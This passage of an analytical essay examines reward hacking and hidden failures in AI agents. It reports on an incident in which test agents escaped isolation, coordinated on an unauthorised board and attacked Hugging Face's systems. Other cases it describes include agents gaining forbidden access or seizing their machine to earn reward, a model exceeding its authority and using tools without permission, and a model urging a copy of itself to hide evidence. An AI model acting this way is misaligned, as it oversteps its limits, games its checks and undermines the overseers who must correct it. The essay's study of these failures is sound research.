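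METR tested a finished model and didn't vary its training, so the result can't show that the reward caused the cheating. METR also notes that the wording of the tasks and surrounding prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The company meant to keep the agents offline and separate from one another, but the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

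Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They soon found a way to produce the secret codes that counted as answers, but believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes.

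METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that learning how the scorer worked was also the most common reason agents gave for joining. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead emphasizes attempts to look up solutions online, which it calls "a primary driver". But OpenAI also reports that many agents had the right code days earlier and kept going because of what they believed about the scorer, so its account is compatible with METR's. METR's account mainly covers 7–13 July and relies heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts. OpenAI was investigating itself, and METR did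 not check OpenAI's report.

OpenAI's scorer checked only the code, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores. Copying the code without solving the task was ordinary reward hacking, but the attack fits goal misgeneralization better, because the agents were trying to satisfy a scorer that didn't exist. A more accurate reward in this test would not have prevented the attack, since they had learned the tendency in training.

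OpenAI looked in its training records for the origin of the behavior. In its technical report, it describes an agent told to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools had no way to set one. It took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model involved in the incident. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to the incident.

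That caution is right, because the model's greater capability might also explain the increase in probing, and OpenAI does not describe a matching run in which such tricks earned no reward. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus experiment did include a version without the reward-hacking training, but Hacker-Opus was not an OpenAI model, and Anthropic deliberately trained it to hack.

Agents mostly used the board to discuss tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part, and agents influenced one another. In later tests, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more, with no change to the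 reward. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies address its causes.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The published reasons come from press reports based largely on a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the model also used outside tools and services without asking for permission.

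The model had improved in another respect. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits. A reward for finished tasks could produce both changes, because an agent that pauses to ask for permission may not finish. Composer had the opposite problem, asking too many questions when there was no penalty for asking. But nobody has published evidence that the reward caused GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour, and OpenAI still plans to investigate.

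### Repairs and their side effects

Companies can repair failures they have identified. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, and Cursor closed its two loopholes. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated all ten of their target failures.

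OpenAI now plans to expand the use of graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses a condition that OpenAI thinks contributed to the July incident, but it creates a new reward to exploit. Suppose a solved task earns 1 and a justified stop earns s. On an impossible task, stopping earns more than cheating if s is greater than c, the chance that cheating succeeds. On a solvable task, let p be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds and f the chance that the grader accepts a false claim that the task is broken. An honest attempt earns more than giving up only if

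p > fs

If c is 0.2, OpenAI could set s at 0.3. But if f is 0.5, the agent would then earn more by giving up on every solvable task where its chance of success was below 0.15. A grader would have trouble keeping f low on the hardest tasks, because nobody may know which are possible. The Composer team has already dealt with a mild version of this problem.

### Do repairs leave hidden failures behind?

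Byrnes worries that the usual loop of training, watching and correcting removes the visible failures and leaves the hidden ones. A high repair rate doesn't rule this out. If a model has 100 faults and its developers find and repair 90, they have fixed every fault they know about, but 10 remain. Anthropic's ten-out-of-ten result has the same limitation, because someone had to choose the targets.

"Hidden" can also mean either that developers have not looked in the right place or that the agent has learned to conceal what it does. Byrnes's more serious forecasts depend on concealment.

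There is already good evidence that developers overlook failures. Agents at OpenAI left their first message for one another during training in May 2026, and one team noticed such messages later that month. The company did not understand what the messages meant until after the attack in July. When it later searched old training records with better monitors, it found rewarded cheating that it had missed.

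The evidence of concealment is more mixed. Some of the agents in the July incident tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer, but OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to fool human reviewers. The agents also described their plans openly in their reasoning. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol mentions a more worrying case, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

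METR was somewhat reassured by how easy GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse ones. That inference is reasonable for a model whose developers avoided training against its chain of thought, but weaker for a successor trained to remove the faults that monitors had found. METR added that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. But a model that had really improved would also show fewer faults, so a drop in visible faults wouldn't show which had happened.

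OpenAI says in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra, the model released before the cancelled 6.1, stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra completed unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model's chain of thought became harder to monitor.

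Astra did better in OpenAI's tests and worse in the institute's, which looks more like a gap in OpenAI's tests than like concealment. Astra did not hide very well, since the institute could read reasoning in which the model recognised that an action was out of bounds and went ahead. The results are what we would expect if Byrnes's claim were true, but they may have other causes. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have realised that it was in a simulation. A more capable model is also likely to complete more of the attacks it attempts.

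Researchers could get better evidence by withholding some tests and monitors from everyone who does the repairs. Byrnes's claim would gain support if a repaired failure disappeared from the developer's own tests but remained common in the withheld ones, or if it returned whenever the context suggested that the model was unmonitored. The claim would lose support if the failure fell by a similar amount across all tests and conditions, and if stronger monitors, later applied to the same records, found little that the original ones had missed. Researchers could also estimate how much an ordinary repair effort misses by planting faults in a model, training it to hide them and counting how many an independent team finds.
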